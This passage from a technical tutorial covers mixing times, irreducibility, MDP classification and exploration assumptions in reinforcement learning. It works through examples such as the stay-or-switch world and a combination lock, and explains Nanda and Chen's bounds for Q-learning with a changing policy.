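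Recording actions along with states adds at most one step to the mixing time. After the first action takes effect, the state evolves exactly as in the state chain, and the policy chooses actions the same way whether or not the chain has mixed.

### Near-deterministic policies can mix slowly

Consider a policy in the stay-or-switch world that stays with probability $\alpha$ in both states ($\alpha$ is now a probability, not a step size). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, use this example to show that mixing times can grow without limit. The matrix is

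$$P_\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha & 1-\alpha\\ 1-\alpha & \alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stationary distribution gives each state probability one half. Suppose that the agent starts in left, and let $x_k$ be the probability that it is there after $k$ steps. It is in left at the next step if it was there and stayed, or was in right and switched, so

$$x_{k+1}=\alpha x_k+(1-\alpha)(1-x_k).$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $x_{k+1}-\tfrac12=(2\alpha-1)(x_k-\tfrac12)$. Each step multiplies the gap by $2\alpha-1$, and the gap starts at one half. For $\alpha$ of at least one half, the distance after $k$ steps is therefore

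$$d(k)=\frac{(2\alpha-1)^k}{2}.$$

For smaller $\alpha$, the gap changes sign at each step, and the distance is $|2\alpha-1|^k/2$. The table shows how many steps the distance takes to reach one quarter, and how long an agent in one state takes, on average, to reach the other.

| Probability of staying | Steps to distance 1/4 | Average wait for the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 347 | 1,000 |
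| 0.99 | 35 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 347 | 1.001 |

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the mixing time grows roughly as $0.35/(1-\alpha)$, so it can be made arbitrarily long by choosing a policy close enough to deterministic. Every policy in the table has an irreducible and aperiodic chain with the same stationary distribution, so those properties put no limit on how long an agent might take to reach a state. With $\alpha=0.999$, an agent that starts in the left state has a 37% chance of not having visited the right state after 1,000 steps.

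At $\alpha=1$ the chain is reducible, and at $\alpha=0$ it has period 2. In both cases the distance from the even distribution stays at one half forever, so the mixing time doesn't distinguish them, but they are very different for a learner. An agent that almost always switches takes 347 steps to mix because its position stays predictable for a long time, but it keeps visiting both states during those steps.

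A near-deterministic policy can mix quickly. When the table of values was close to optimal, Nanda and Chen's exploration scheme made the agent choose "right" as its next state about 95% of the time, wherever it was. Because the next state doesn't depend on the current one, the chain mixes in a single step, but the agent spends only about 5% of its time in "left".

Nanda and Chen give another example, with two states. The agent moves from the first state to the second with probability $p$ and otherwise stays, and it always returns from the second state to the first. In the long run, it spends a fraction $p/(1+p)$ of its time in the second state, which falls to zero as $p$ does. If $p=0.01$, the agent is in the second state about once in 101 steps, although the chain is within 0.01 of its stationary distribution after one step. A short mixing time therefore guarantees good coverage only if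 the stationary distribution gives every state a reasonable share. This is why the every-policy assumption usually includes a lower bound on these shares as well as an upper bound on mixing times.

Whether mixing can be arbitrarily slow also depends on the environment. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) considers games in which every pair of deterministic policies produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. There are finitely many such pairs, so for some number of steps $r$, every entry of $P^r$ is positive for all of them. If the players randomize, choosing one of each player's possible actions in each state gives a deterministic pair. The randomizing players can follow any path that this pair can, so every entry of their $P^r$ is positive too. The entries vary continuously with the policies, and the set of all policies is closed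 and bounded, so the entries have a positive lower bound across all pairs. One geometric bound on mixing therefore covers every pair of policies.

This result does not apply to the stay-or-switch world because two of its deterministic policies, always staying and always switching, fail the condition. Chen and colleagues show that an agent in such a world can still bound its mixing time by giving every action at least a fixed positive probability.

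### Why proofs can do without aperiodicity

Since an irreducible chain visits every state at a fixed long-run rate even if it has a period, a learner has no obvious need for aperiodicity. Proofs assume it because they use the geometric bound. They can get the same benefit from a different chain, called the lazy chain, with matrix

$$\mathcal P=\frac{P+I}{2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At each step, the lazy chain tosses a fair coin and either moves as the original chain would or stays put. It has no period, because it can stay in any state. It can make every move that the original can, so it is irreducible if the original is. And it has the same stationary distribution, since both moving by $P$ and staying put leave $\mu$ unchanged.

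The agent never follows the lazy chain. Nanda and Chen use it only in their proof, to solve what is known as the Poisson equation. The idea is easiest to see for visits to left under one fixed policy. Let $y(s)$ be $1-\mu(\text{left})$ if $s$ is left and $-\mu(\text{left})$ otherwise. Adding up $y$ along a run gives the number of visits to left minus the number that its long-run share predicts. The Poisson equation asks for a function $x$ with

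$$x(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s,s')x(s')=y(s).$$

Write $(Px)(s)$ for the sum in this equation, which is the expected value of $x$ at the next step. Then the excess of visits over the first $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}y(S_k)=x(S_0)-x(S_n)+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big[x(S_{k+1})-(Px)(S_k)\big].$$

The difference $x(S_0)-x(S_n)$ stays bounded however long the run is. Each term in square brackets is the gap between an outcome and its expected value, so these terms average out to zero. Dividing by $n$ shows that the share of visits approaches $\mu(\text{left})$.

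The usual formula for $x$ is the infinite sum $y+Py+P^2y+\cdots$, which can fail to converge if the chain has a period. For the agent that always switches, $y$ is $\tfrac12$ in left and $-\tfrac12$ in right. Starting from left, the terms of the sum alternate between $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the running total never settles. The equation still has a solution, and the lazy chain finds it. Because $I-\mathcal P$ is half of $I-P$, the function

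$$x=\tfrac12\left(y+\mathcal Py+\mathcal P^2y+\cdots\right)$$

solves the original equation, and this sum always converges. For the agent that always switches, $\mathcal Py$ is zero, so $x$ is $\tfrac14$ in left and $-\tfrac14$ in right. The terms in square brackets vanish because nothing is random, and the number of visits to left is never more than one half away from $n/2$.

The lazy chain also separates the two causes of slow mixing in the table, because it removes the delay from near-periodic movement but not the delay from rarely reaching a state. When the agent stays with probability 0.001, the lazy chain mixes in one step. When the agent stays with probability 0.999, the lazy chain needs 693 steps, about twice as many as the original.

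Nanda and Chen's problem is harder because the policy, and with it the Poisson equation, changes at every step. They therefore also bound how much the equation's solution can change when the policy changes slightly. Their analysis assumes only irreducibility, and they say two earlier analyses of Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy had already dropped aperiodicity. Li and colleagues, who also don't assume aperiodicity, prove that in any irreducible chain, the probability of a large gap between observed and long-run transition frequencies shrinks exponentially with the length of the run.

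### Ergodic chains and ergodic rewards

A finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic is called ergodic. The word has another meaning for rewards, and Baumann and colleagues explain how the two meanings are related. Their definition compares the average reward at a given step over infinitely many separate runs with the average reward over all the steps of a single endless run, both under a fixed policy. The rewards are ergodic if these averages are equal at every step with probability 1. Asymptotic ergodicity is weaker and only requires the average over runs to approach the single-run average as time passes.

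An ergodic chain does not by itself guarantee fully ergodic rewards. If the wandering agent always starts in left, its expected reward is 0 at the first step and then approaches the long-run average of two thirds, so its rewards are only asymptotically ergodic. Baumann and colleagues prove that an ergodic chain gives fully ergodic rewards if the starting state comes from the stationary distribution.

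Rewards can also be ergodic when the chain is not. Suppose the agent always switches and is equally likely to start in either state. At every step, half of all runs are in right, so the average reward over runs is one half. Each run also averages one half over time, even though the chain has period 2. If the agent always stays instead, the average over runs is still one half, but each run earns either 0 forever or 1 forever.

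Baumann and colleagues study cases where the average over runs is a poor guide for a single agent. In one of their examples, an agent starts with 100 units of wealth and repeatedly bets all its wealth on a fair coin toss. Heads adds 50% to its wealth and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical agent loses about 5% per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is about 110, but three of the four are losses. The reward depends on the wealth accumulated so far. Adding wealth to the state makes the process a Markov chain again, but its distribution never settles.

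Another example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. Its rewards are not ergodic, because the first trip has a positive expected reward while the long-run average is zero. They do meet the weaker definition, asymptotic ergodicity, because almost every robot is eventually destroyed and the average over runs also falls to zero. Asymptotic ergodicity therefore does not show that a policy is safe.

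Ergodic rewards do not guarantee that the agent keeps visiting every state. Baumann and colleagues prove that rewards are asymptotically ergodic whenever the chain is aperiodic and always ends up in the same closed group of states, all reachable from one another. The chain may leave other states permanently. In the stay-or-switch world, an agent that switches in left and stays in right satisfies this condition. Every run earns 1 at every step from the second onward, so the long-run average within a run matches the average across runs, but the agent never returns to left.

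## Assuming it of every policy or of one

The stay-or-switch world has four deterministic policies, and only always switching produces an irreducible chain. An agent that always stays never leaves its starting state, and an agent that stays in one state and switches in the other gets stuck in the state where it stays. Any policy with some chance of switching in each state keeps visiting both. The world therefore satisfies the one-policy assumption, and it fails the every-policy assumption only because some policies never switch in at least one state.

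Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, use a general version of this fact. In any finite MDP, all policies that give every action positive probability have the same transient states.

### Classes of MDP

A recurrent class is a closed set of states that can all reach one another. Every finite chain has at least one, and a chain is irreducible if a single recurrent class contains every state. Researchers classify MDPs by the recurrent classes that policies can create, mostly using the terms in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*.

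| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Every policy produces an irreducible chain | The slippery world: stay-or-switch, but each action has the other's effect 10% of the time |
| Unichain | Every deterministic policy produces one recurrent class, possibly with transient states as well | A start state that always leads to an end state, which leads only to itself |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy can lead from the first to the second | The stay-or-switch world |
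| Weakly communicating | The states of some closed set can reach one another in this way, and all other states are transient under every policy | The stay-or-switch world with an extra state that leads into left and has no way in |
| Multichain | None | Left and right each lead only to themselves |

The start-and-end world is unichain but not communicating, because nothing leads back to the start. The stay-or-switch world is communicating but not unichain, because always staying creates two recurrent classes. The stay-or-switch world fails both conditions if we add a state that can't be reached from the others.

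An MDP can be both unichain and communicating without being recurrent. If the agent can no longer stay in left, for example, it can still reach each state from the other, and no policy creates two recurrent classes. But an agent that always stays in right never returns to left.

Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP of either kind is weakly communicating. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, stress the difference between "every" and "some" in these definitions and consider the unichain condition too stringent. If transitions are deterministic, an MDP is unichain only if every two cycles share a state, so an environment where the agent can stand still in two different places is not unichain. Connecting two unichain environments with a path in each direction generally produces an environment that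 is not unichain either, because each usually has a cycle of its own.

The names vary between papers. Ortner's *A Short Note on Stationary Distributions of Unichain Markov Decision Processes* uses "unichain" for what the table calls recurrent. In *Optimal Nudging* (2015), an MDP is multichain only if some policy has more than one recurrent class, whereas Lee and Ryu's multichain class includes every finite MDP. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) uses "single-chain" for weakly communicating.

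The unichain condition is popular in work on long-run average reward because it makes each policy's average the same from every starting state. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, argues that the weakly communicating condition is more natural for studying whether the best achievable average depends on the starting state. In the stay-or-switch world, always staying earns 0 or 1 per step depending on where the agent begins, but the best average is 1 from either state. The best average is the same from all starting states in every weakly communicating MDP, and Tsitsiklis shows that in any other MDP it differs between starting states for a whole range of rewards.

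A learner may need more than the unichain condition, which allows transient states that the learner visits only finitely often. *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs* (Kalathil, Borkar and Jain, 2014) studies how one player in a two-player game can steer its average costs into a target set. The paper's strategy for known transition probabilities works in the unichain case, but its learning algorithm needs enough exploration, so the paper assumes that every pair of strategies produces an irreducible chain.

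### The one-policy assumption is the communicating condition

The transition graph has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever some action in $s$ has a positive probability of leading to $s'$. The graph is strongly connected if a path of arrows leads from every state to every other.

An MDP is communicating exactly when this graph is strongly connected. If a policy can take the agent from one state to another, the agent's route follows arrows in the graph. Conversely, if arrows lead from one state to another, the shortest route visits no state twice, so a policy can follow it by choosing, in each state along the way, an action that may lead to the next.

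The one-policy assumption holds exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every state to every other. If some policy produces an irreducible chain, every transition it can make is an arrow, so the graph is strongly connected. Conversely, if the graph is strongly connected, a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability has some chance of following each arrow. It can therefore get from any state to any other, so its chain is irreducible.

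The communicating condition allows a different policy for each pair of states, while the one-policy assumption requires a single policy that works for all pairs. The proof gets from the first to the second by using a randomized policy, which is sometimes necessary. Suppose three states lie in a line, and the agent can step only to a neighbouring state. A deterministic policy always leaves the middle state in the same direction, so it never returns to the opposite end, but a policy that chooses the direction by coin toss keeps visiting all three states.

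### What "minimal" means

Hamza and Chen describe the one-policy assumption as minimal for exploring the state space, because without it no single run can visit every state infinitely often. To prove this, suppose some run does visit every state infinitely often, and pick any two states $s$ and $s'$. After a visit to $s$, the run eventually reaches $s'$, and every transition in between follows an arrow, so the graph contains a route from $s$ to $s'$. Since this is true of any two states, the graph is strongly connected, and some policy produces an irreducible chain.

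The argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it changes its policy at every step, remembers its whole history or knows all the transition probabilities in advance. The assumption is that an irreducible policy exists, and the agent doesn't have to know or use it.

However, an agent can act well in environments that violate the assumption. The start-and-end world violates it, but an agent that has left the start state never has to make a decision there again. In any weakly communicating MDP, the agent eventually leaves the transient states for good, and the closed set that remains satisfies the one-policy assumption on its own. Arora and colleagues note that if transitions are deterministic, every learner reaches this set within as many steps as there are states.

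A minimal assumption can also leave the agent needing many samples. Hamza and Chen bound the number of samples that their actor-critic method needs. The bound grows with the fourth power of $1/\mu_{\min}$ for one version of the critic and the fifth power for the other, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run fraction of time that the behaviour policy spends in its least-visited state. Halving $\mu_{\min}$ multiplies the bound by 16 or 32, with everything else fixed.

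### Asking it of an optimal policy

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* assumes that at least one deterministic optimal policy has an irreducible Markov chain that mixes at a geometric rate. For its version with linear function approximation, the paper relaxes this assumption by allowing the optimal policy to be randomized.

The method in that paper collects data with the same policy that it is improving, so over time the agent takes optimal actions more and more often. If optimal actions lead everywhere, the agent keeps exploring as it improves. Suppose a policy gives the optimal action in each state a probability of at least $p$, and let $\nu^*$ be the smallest long-run share of any state under the optimal policy. The paper proves that every state's share is then at least

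$$\frac{p^{b}\,\nu^*}{2},$$

where $b$ is a number of steps after which the optimal policy reaches each state with at least half its long-run probability. With $p=0.5$, $b=3$ and $\nu^*=0.2$, each state gets at least 1.25% of the agent's time. The agent can ignore all the other actions and still visit every state.

This assumption is stronger than the one-policy assumption, and it does not hold in the stay-or-switch world. The only optimal policy there switches in the left state and stays in the right state, so it never returns to the left. In the three-state line, no deterministic policy is irreducible, so the original version fails whatever the rewards are. The relaxed version holds there only if both directions are equally good from the middle. The assumption suits tasks whose best solution keeps passing through every state, but it excludes tasks in which the agent should find one good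 state and stay there.

### One bound for all policies

Hamza and Chen write out the common mixing bound that usually accompanies the every-policy assumption. There are constants $c>0$ and $\rho<1$ such that for every number of steps $k$,

$$\sup_{\pi}\max_s d_{TV}\big(P_\pi^k(s,\cdot),\mu_\pi\big)\leq c\rho^k.$$

The usual assumption is that the stationary distributions have a positive lower bound, so that $\mu_\pi(s)$ is at least some positive constant that is the same for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$. If a paper assumes this bound only for the policies that the algorithm generates, nobody can verify it without first analysing the algorithm.

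In a finite MDP, both constants and the floor exist whenever every policy, deterministic or not, produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. The argument from *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* in the previous section gives a number of steps $r$ and a $\delta>0$ such that every entry of $P_\pi^r$ is at least $\delta$, for every policy. Then

$$\mu_\pi(s')=\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)P_\pi^r(s,s')\geq\delta,$$

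so $\delta$ is a floor. The common bound on mixing follows from the same $r$ and $\delta$, as before.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) derives the floor more directly. The stationary distribution of an irreducible chain is the only solution of a set of linear equations whose coefficients vary continuously with the policy, so the distribution does too. The set of all policies is compact (here, closed and bounded), and a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. Some policy therefore gives some state the lowest possible share, and irreducibility makes that share positive. This step works even if the chains are periodic.

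Compactness proves that the constants exist but doesn't show how large they are. In the slippery world, the agent changes state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 under every policy. Every chain therefore mixes within 4 steps, and the agent spends at least 10% of its time in each state. If actions slip only once in a thousand times, the every-policy assumption still holds. But the chain then takes 347 steps to mix if the agent always tries to stay, and an agent that tries to leave the left state and stay in the right one spends only 0.1% of its time in the left state.

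The argument can fail if the assumption covers only policies that give every action positive probability. These policies do not form a closed set, since they can come arbitrarily close to a deterministic policy whose chain is reducible or periodic. For example, in the stay-or-switch world from Chen and colleagues, the mixing time grows without limit as the probability of staying approaches 1.

One solution is to consider only soft policies with a common margin, meaning policies that give every action at least the same fixed positive probability. The policies with a margin of at least 0.1 form a compact set. In the stay-or-switch world, they have the same bounds as all policies have in the slippery world, because the agent's own randomness has the same effect as the slips.

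### Which chain the assumption is about

The previous section showed that no deterministic policy makes the state-action chain irreducible if any state offers a choice of actions. If the every-policy assumption applied to state-action chains and included deterministic policies, it would hold only in environments where every state offers only one action.

The assumption makes sense if it refers to the state chain, as it does in Arda and Eryilmaz's paper. Even an agent that always chooses stay in the slippery world then satisfies the assumption, because slips move it between left and right. The agent's state-action chain also converges to a unique stationary distribution, but that distribution gives zero probability to the two pairs that involve switch, so a Q-learner would never update half its table.

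Another option is to keep the state-action chain and consider only policies that give every action positive probability, as *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) does. The paper proves a common mixing rate for those policies whose action probabilities share a lower bound.

A floor on the long-run shares of state-action pairs always requires a lower bound on the action probabilities, because the share of the pair $(s,a)$ is $\mu_\pi(s)\pi(a|s)$, which is never more than $\pi(a|s)$. As a policy becomes nearly deterministic, the shares of the pairs it neglects fall towards zero, even in the slippery world, where the state chain mixes within 4 steps whatever the agent does.

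### What can be checked

Anyone who knows which transitions are possible can quickly check the one-policy assumption. They can start from any state, follow the transitions forward to find every state it can reach, and then follow them backward to find every state that can reach it. The graph is strongly connected if both searches find all the states. Tsitsiklis points out that similar graph methods can check the weakly communicating condition in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the MDP's size.

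Checking whether every policy is irreducible might seem to require going through the policies one by one. Nanda and Chen's ring, with twenty states and ten actions, has $10^{20}$ deterministic policies. But it is enough to check, for each state $t$, whether the agent can avoid $t$ forever:

1. Start with the set of all states except $t$.
2. Delete any state in which every action has some chance of leading outside the set.
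3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to delete.

If any states remain, some policy keeps the agent among them forever, so the chain under that policy is not irreducible. If no states remain for any choice of $t$, every policy reaches every state from every other state. In the stay-or-switch world with the left state as $t$, the right state remains because the agent can stay there.

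The unichain condition is weaker than requiring every policy to be irreducible, but it is much harder to check. Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy creates more than one recurrent class is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all MDPs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof translates 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about an MDP. A 3SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

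Tsitsiklis's MDP has two hubs, $a$ and $b$, and the agent passes through one of them every third step. Each variable has a true state and a false state, where the agent chooses which hub to visit next. From hub $b$, the agent moves to a randomly chosen variable and picks its true or false state. From hub $a$, it may do the same or land on a randomly chosen clause. If it lands on a clause, it picks one of the clause's three terms and goes to the matching state, which for "not $x_2$" is the false state of $x_2$.

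If a policy has two recurrent classes, each must contain one hub, and the agent must never cross from one hub to the other. For each variable, one of the two states must then lead back to $a$ and the other to $b$. The states that lead back to $a$ define a truth assignment. An agent that lands on a clause can return to $a$ only if this assignment makes one of the clause's terms true. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

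Some cases can be solved in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis notes that this is true for deterministic transitions, and *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives algorithms for MDPs with a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, or a state where the agent can stay forever by repeating one action. In both of these cases, the MDP fails to be unichain exactly when the agent can avoid that state forever, so running the deletion procedure once, with that state as $t$, determines whether the MDP is unichain.

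A learner usually doesn't know in advance which transitions are possible. It can sometimes confirm from experience that these conditions hold, because each transition it observes is an arrow, and more arrows never break a condition that already holds. But it can't tell from experience alone that a condition fails, because a transition it has never seen may just be rare.

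## How one exploring policy gives coverage under all soft policies

If one policy makes the state chain irreducible, so does every policy that gives each action positive probability. A proof about learning speed also needs a lower bound on the share of time the learner spends in each state, which comes from comparing the learner's transition probabilities with those of the irreducible policy.

### Comparing two policies

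Let $\pi_b$ be an exploring policy, meaning one whose state chain is irreducible. Let $\pi$ be a soft policy with margin $\lambda$, so that it gives every action a probability of at least $\lambda$ in every state. Then for any two states,

$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)\;\geq\;\lambda\sum_a \pi_b(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)=\lambda P_{\pi_b}(s,s').$$

The inequality holds because $\pi(a|s)$ is at least $\lambda$ and $\pi_b(a|s)$ is at most 1. The soft policy therefore makes any move with at least $\lambda$ times the probability that the exploring policy makes it.

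The probability of a path of $r$ steps is the product of $r$ transition probabilities, so each path is at least $\lambda^r$ times as likely under the soft policy $\pi$ as under the exploring policy $\pi_b$. Summing over the paths between two states gives $P_\pi^r\geq\lambda^r P_{\pi_b}^r$ in every entry. Any state that can be reached from another in $r$ steps under $\pi_b$ can therefore be reached in $r$ steps under $\pi$, so the chain under $\pi$ is also irreducible.

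To turn this into a minimum share of time, one needs a single $r$ for which every entry of the $r$-th power is positive. No such $r$ exists if the exploring policy's chain has a period, so Nanda and Chen make the comparison between lazy chains, which stay put on a coin toss. The inequality survives, because both lazy chains stay put with the same extra probability of one half. Let $\delta$ be the smallest entry of $\mathcal P_{\pi_b}^r$. Since the lazy chain has the same stationary distribution as the original,

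$$\mu_\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}\mu_\pi(s')\,\mathcal P_\pi^r(s',s)\geq\lambda^r\delta .$$

The agent takes each action on at least a fraction $\lambda$ of its visits to a state, so every state-action pair gets a share of at least $\lambda^{r+1}\delta$. Nanda and Chen's lemma gives a slightly lower minimum, with an extra factor of $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest long-run share of any state under $\pi_b$.

In the stay-or-switch world, always switching is an exploring policy. Its lazy chain moves to either state with probability one half, so $r=1$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$. A soft policy with a margin of 0.1 therefore spends at least 5% of its time in each state. The true minimum is 10%, as in the slippery world.

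The inequality holds for every exploring policy in the environment, so a proof can use whichever one gives the highest minimum. It also holds for joint policies, but the bound is weaker by an amount that depends on the number of agents.

### A learner that changes its policy at every step

Nanda and Chen apply this to Q-learning with the scheme described earlier, in which the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows a softmax of its current table with temperature $\tau$. Each action has a probability of at least $\lambda=\epsilon/|\mathcal A|$ whatever the table contains, so every policy the learner could adopt is soft with the same margin, and the minimum share applies to all of them.

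The softmax is used for the proof because its action probabilities change gradually, whereas a greedy rule can switch actions when two entries change by a tiny amount. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, one update changes the table by at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The action probabilities in any state then change by at most $2\alpha/(\tau(1-\gamma))$ in total, which limits how much the chain's transition probabilities can change in one step. Earlier analyses of changing policies in actor-critic methods and games required the policy to change much more slowly than the value estimates. Nanda and Chen drop that requirement.

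Let $e_k=\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty$ be the largest error in the table after $k$ steps. Their main theorem bounds its expected square:

$$\mathbb E\big[e_k^2\big]\leq 3e_0^2\,(1-\alpha c_1)^k+V(\alpha),$$

$$c_1=\tfrac12\lambda^r\mu_{\min}\,\delta\,(1-\gamma).$$

The first term is the remaining initial error. To see where $c_1$ comes from, suppose the agent visits a pair on a fraction $d$ of steps. On average, each step moves that pair's entry a fraction $\alpha d$ of the way to its target. The target can also be wrong, but by at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table. The largest error is therefore multiplied by about $1-\alpha d(1-\gamma)$ per step, where $d$ is now the share of the least-visited pair. Comparing the policies gives a lower bound on $d$.

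The second term, $V(\alpha)$, comes from random variation, which never averages out completely when the step size is fixed. It is roughly proportional to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this variation but slows the decay of the initial error. To bring the expected error down to $\xi$, one chooses $\alpha$ proportional to $\xi^2$ and runs the algorithm for a number of steps proportional to $1/\alpha$, apart from logarithms. For small $\xi$, Nanda and Chen's corollary puts the number of steps at no more than the order of

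$$\frac{(r+1)\,\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)\,\log(3e_0/\xi)}{\lambda^{4r+2}\,\mu_{\min}^4\,\pi_{b,\min}\,\delta^4\,(1-\gamma)^5}\cdot\frac{1}{\xi^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $\pi_{b,\min}$ is the smallest action probability of the exploring policy, which one can assume to be positive. Halving $\xi$ roughly quadruples the bound. Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy has the same dependence on accuracy, so a changing policy doesn't worsen it.

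The dependence on exploration is much steeper. If $r=3$, then $4r+2=14$, and halving the exploration probability multiplies the bound by $2^{14}=16{,}384$. The exponent is more than four times $r$ because the minimum share determines how fast the initial error decays, how much noise remains at a given step size, and how long successive observations stay correlated. The theorem has $\lambda^r$ in $c_1$, where the lemma on pairs would give $\lambda^{r+1}$, but correcting this slight inconsistency would make the dependence even steeper.

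### Is the exponential growth real?

The bound can be very pessimistic. In Nanda and Chen's ring of twenty states, the agent needs 19 moves to reach the state just behind it, so $r$ is at least 19. They run their learner with $\epsilon=0.1$ and ten actions, which gives $\lambda=0.01$. The factor $\lambda^{-(4r+2)}$ is therefore at least $10^{156}$. Yet the agent moves to the next state with probability at least 0.01 at every step, so a full lap takes at most 2,000 steps on average.

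The ring is easy because an agent that fails to move stays where it is and can try again, so it can spread its moves over any number of steps. But the comparison of policies counts only the paths on which the soft policy imitates the exploring policy for $r$ steps in a row.

A combination lock removes this freedom. A lock with $n$ choices has $n+1$ states. In each of the first $n$ states, one correct action moves the agent to the next state, and every other action returns it to the start. In the last state, the lock is open and every action returns the agent to the start. The policy that always picks the correct action visits every state in turn, so the one-policy assumption holds.

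Suppose the agent picks the right action with probability $p$ in each state, and let $E_n$ be the expected number of steps it takes to open the lock. It first has to get past $n-1$ choices and then act once more. With probability $1-p$ that last action is wrong and the agent starts over, so

$$E_n=E_{n-1}+1+(1-p)E_n .$$

Solving for $E_n$ gives $E_n=(E_{n-1}+1)/p$, and since $E_0=0$,

$$E_n=\frac1p+\frac1{p^2}+\cdots+\frac1{p^n}.$$

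With two actions per state and a fair coin toss for each choice, a lock with twenty choices takes 2,097,150 steps on average.

A learner can easily pick the right action less often than a coin toss would. If wrong actions give a small reward and only the open lock gives a large one, a learner that has never opened the lock comes to prefer the wrong actions. It then picks the right ones only when it explores, so $p$ is close to $\lambda$. The table shows the expected number of steps.

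| Right actions needed in a row | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 420 | 1,640 |
| 3 | 14 | 8,420 | 65,640 |
| 5 | 62 | 3,368,420 | 105,025,640 |

The exponential growth therefore does occur for agents that explore by taking random actions. An agent that remembers which actions it has tried and seeks out the ones it hasn't can open the lock far sooner.

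With three choices, halving exploration multiplies the wait by 7.8, while Nanda and Chen's bound grows by a factor of 16,384 for the same $r=3$. For the policy that always picks the right action, the smallest entry of the third power of the lazy chain is $\tfrac18$, so the comparison between policies guarantees that the agent spends at least $\lambda^3/8$ of its steps in the open state, or one step in 64,000 at $\lambda=0.05$. The actual share is one step in 8,421, and it also shrinks roughly as $\lambda^3$, so the comparison does not explain why the bound grows so much faster than the wait.

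Learning takes longer than a first visit because the agent must visit each pair many times. For a fixed behaviour policy, Nanda and Chen cite bounds that grow in inverse proportion to the share of the rarest pair. In the three-choice lock this share is about $\lambda^4$, so halving $\lambda$ would multiply such a bound by about 16. The rest of the factor of 16,384 comes from how the proof handles a changing policy. Nobody has shown that a changing policy really slows learning this much, and Nanda and Chen name the missing lower bound as the main open question.

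### Exploring costs reward

As the two-action world showed, exploring for ever costs reward even when the table is correct. Nanda and Chen's second theorem bounds the loss by comparing $Q^{\pi_k}$, the true values of the policy the learner is following, with the optimal values:

$$\mathbb E\|Q^{\pi_k}-Q^*\|_\infty^2\leq 12\gamma^2H^2\,\mathbb E\big[e_k^2\big]+12\epsilon^2H^4+3\tau^2H^2(\ln|\mathcal A|)^2.$$

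Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the last term is for the exponential softmax. The first term comes from errors in the table, which more exploration helps to remove. The other two come from the exploration and grow with $\epsilon$ and $\tau$.

Their simulations use the ring, with a reward of 1 for moving, 0 for staying and a discount factor of 0.99. The correct values are 100 for moving and 99 for staying. They started the table at 90 for moving and 100 for staying, so that the learner would at first strongly prefer staying. With $\epsilon=\tau=0.1$, the learner's table converged, but more slowly and with more variation between runs than that of a Q-learner that always chose actions uniformly at random.

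The action probabilities explain the difference. At the start, the learner moves in only about 1% of steps, compared with 10% for the uniform policy. Once its table is nearly correct, it moves in about 91% of steps and tries each of the nine staying actions in only 1%, so the entries for those actions improve slowly.

With the changing policy, the agent collects more reward as it learns. The uniform policy has a value of 10 in every state, however accurate the table becomes. The learner with $\epsilon=0.1$ ends up with a policy whose value is about 91, and the one with $\epsilon=0.01$ reaches about 99. Nanda and Chen tried four values of $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and found that less exploration gave slower convergence and a better final policy, as their theorem predicts. But the predicted loss is far too large. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the exploration term alone allows an error of more than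 3,000, although no value in the environment exceeds 100.

They also ran the learner with the temperature $\tau$ set to zero, which makes it greedy except when it explores. Their theorem does not cover this case, but the learner still converged with $\epsilon=0.1$. It did not converge when both $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ were zero.

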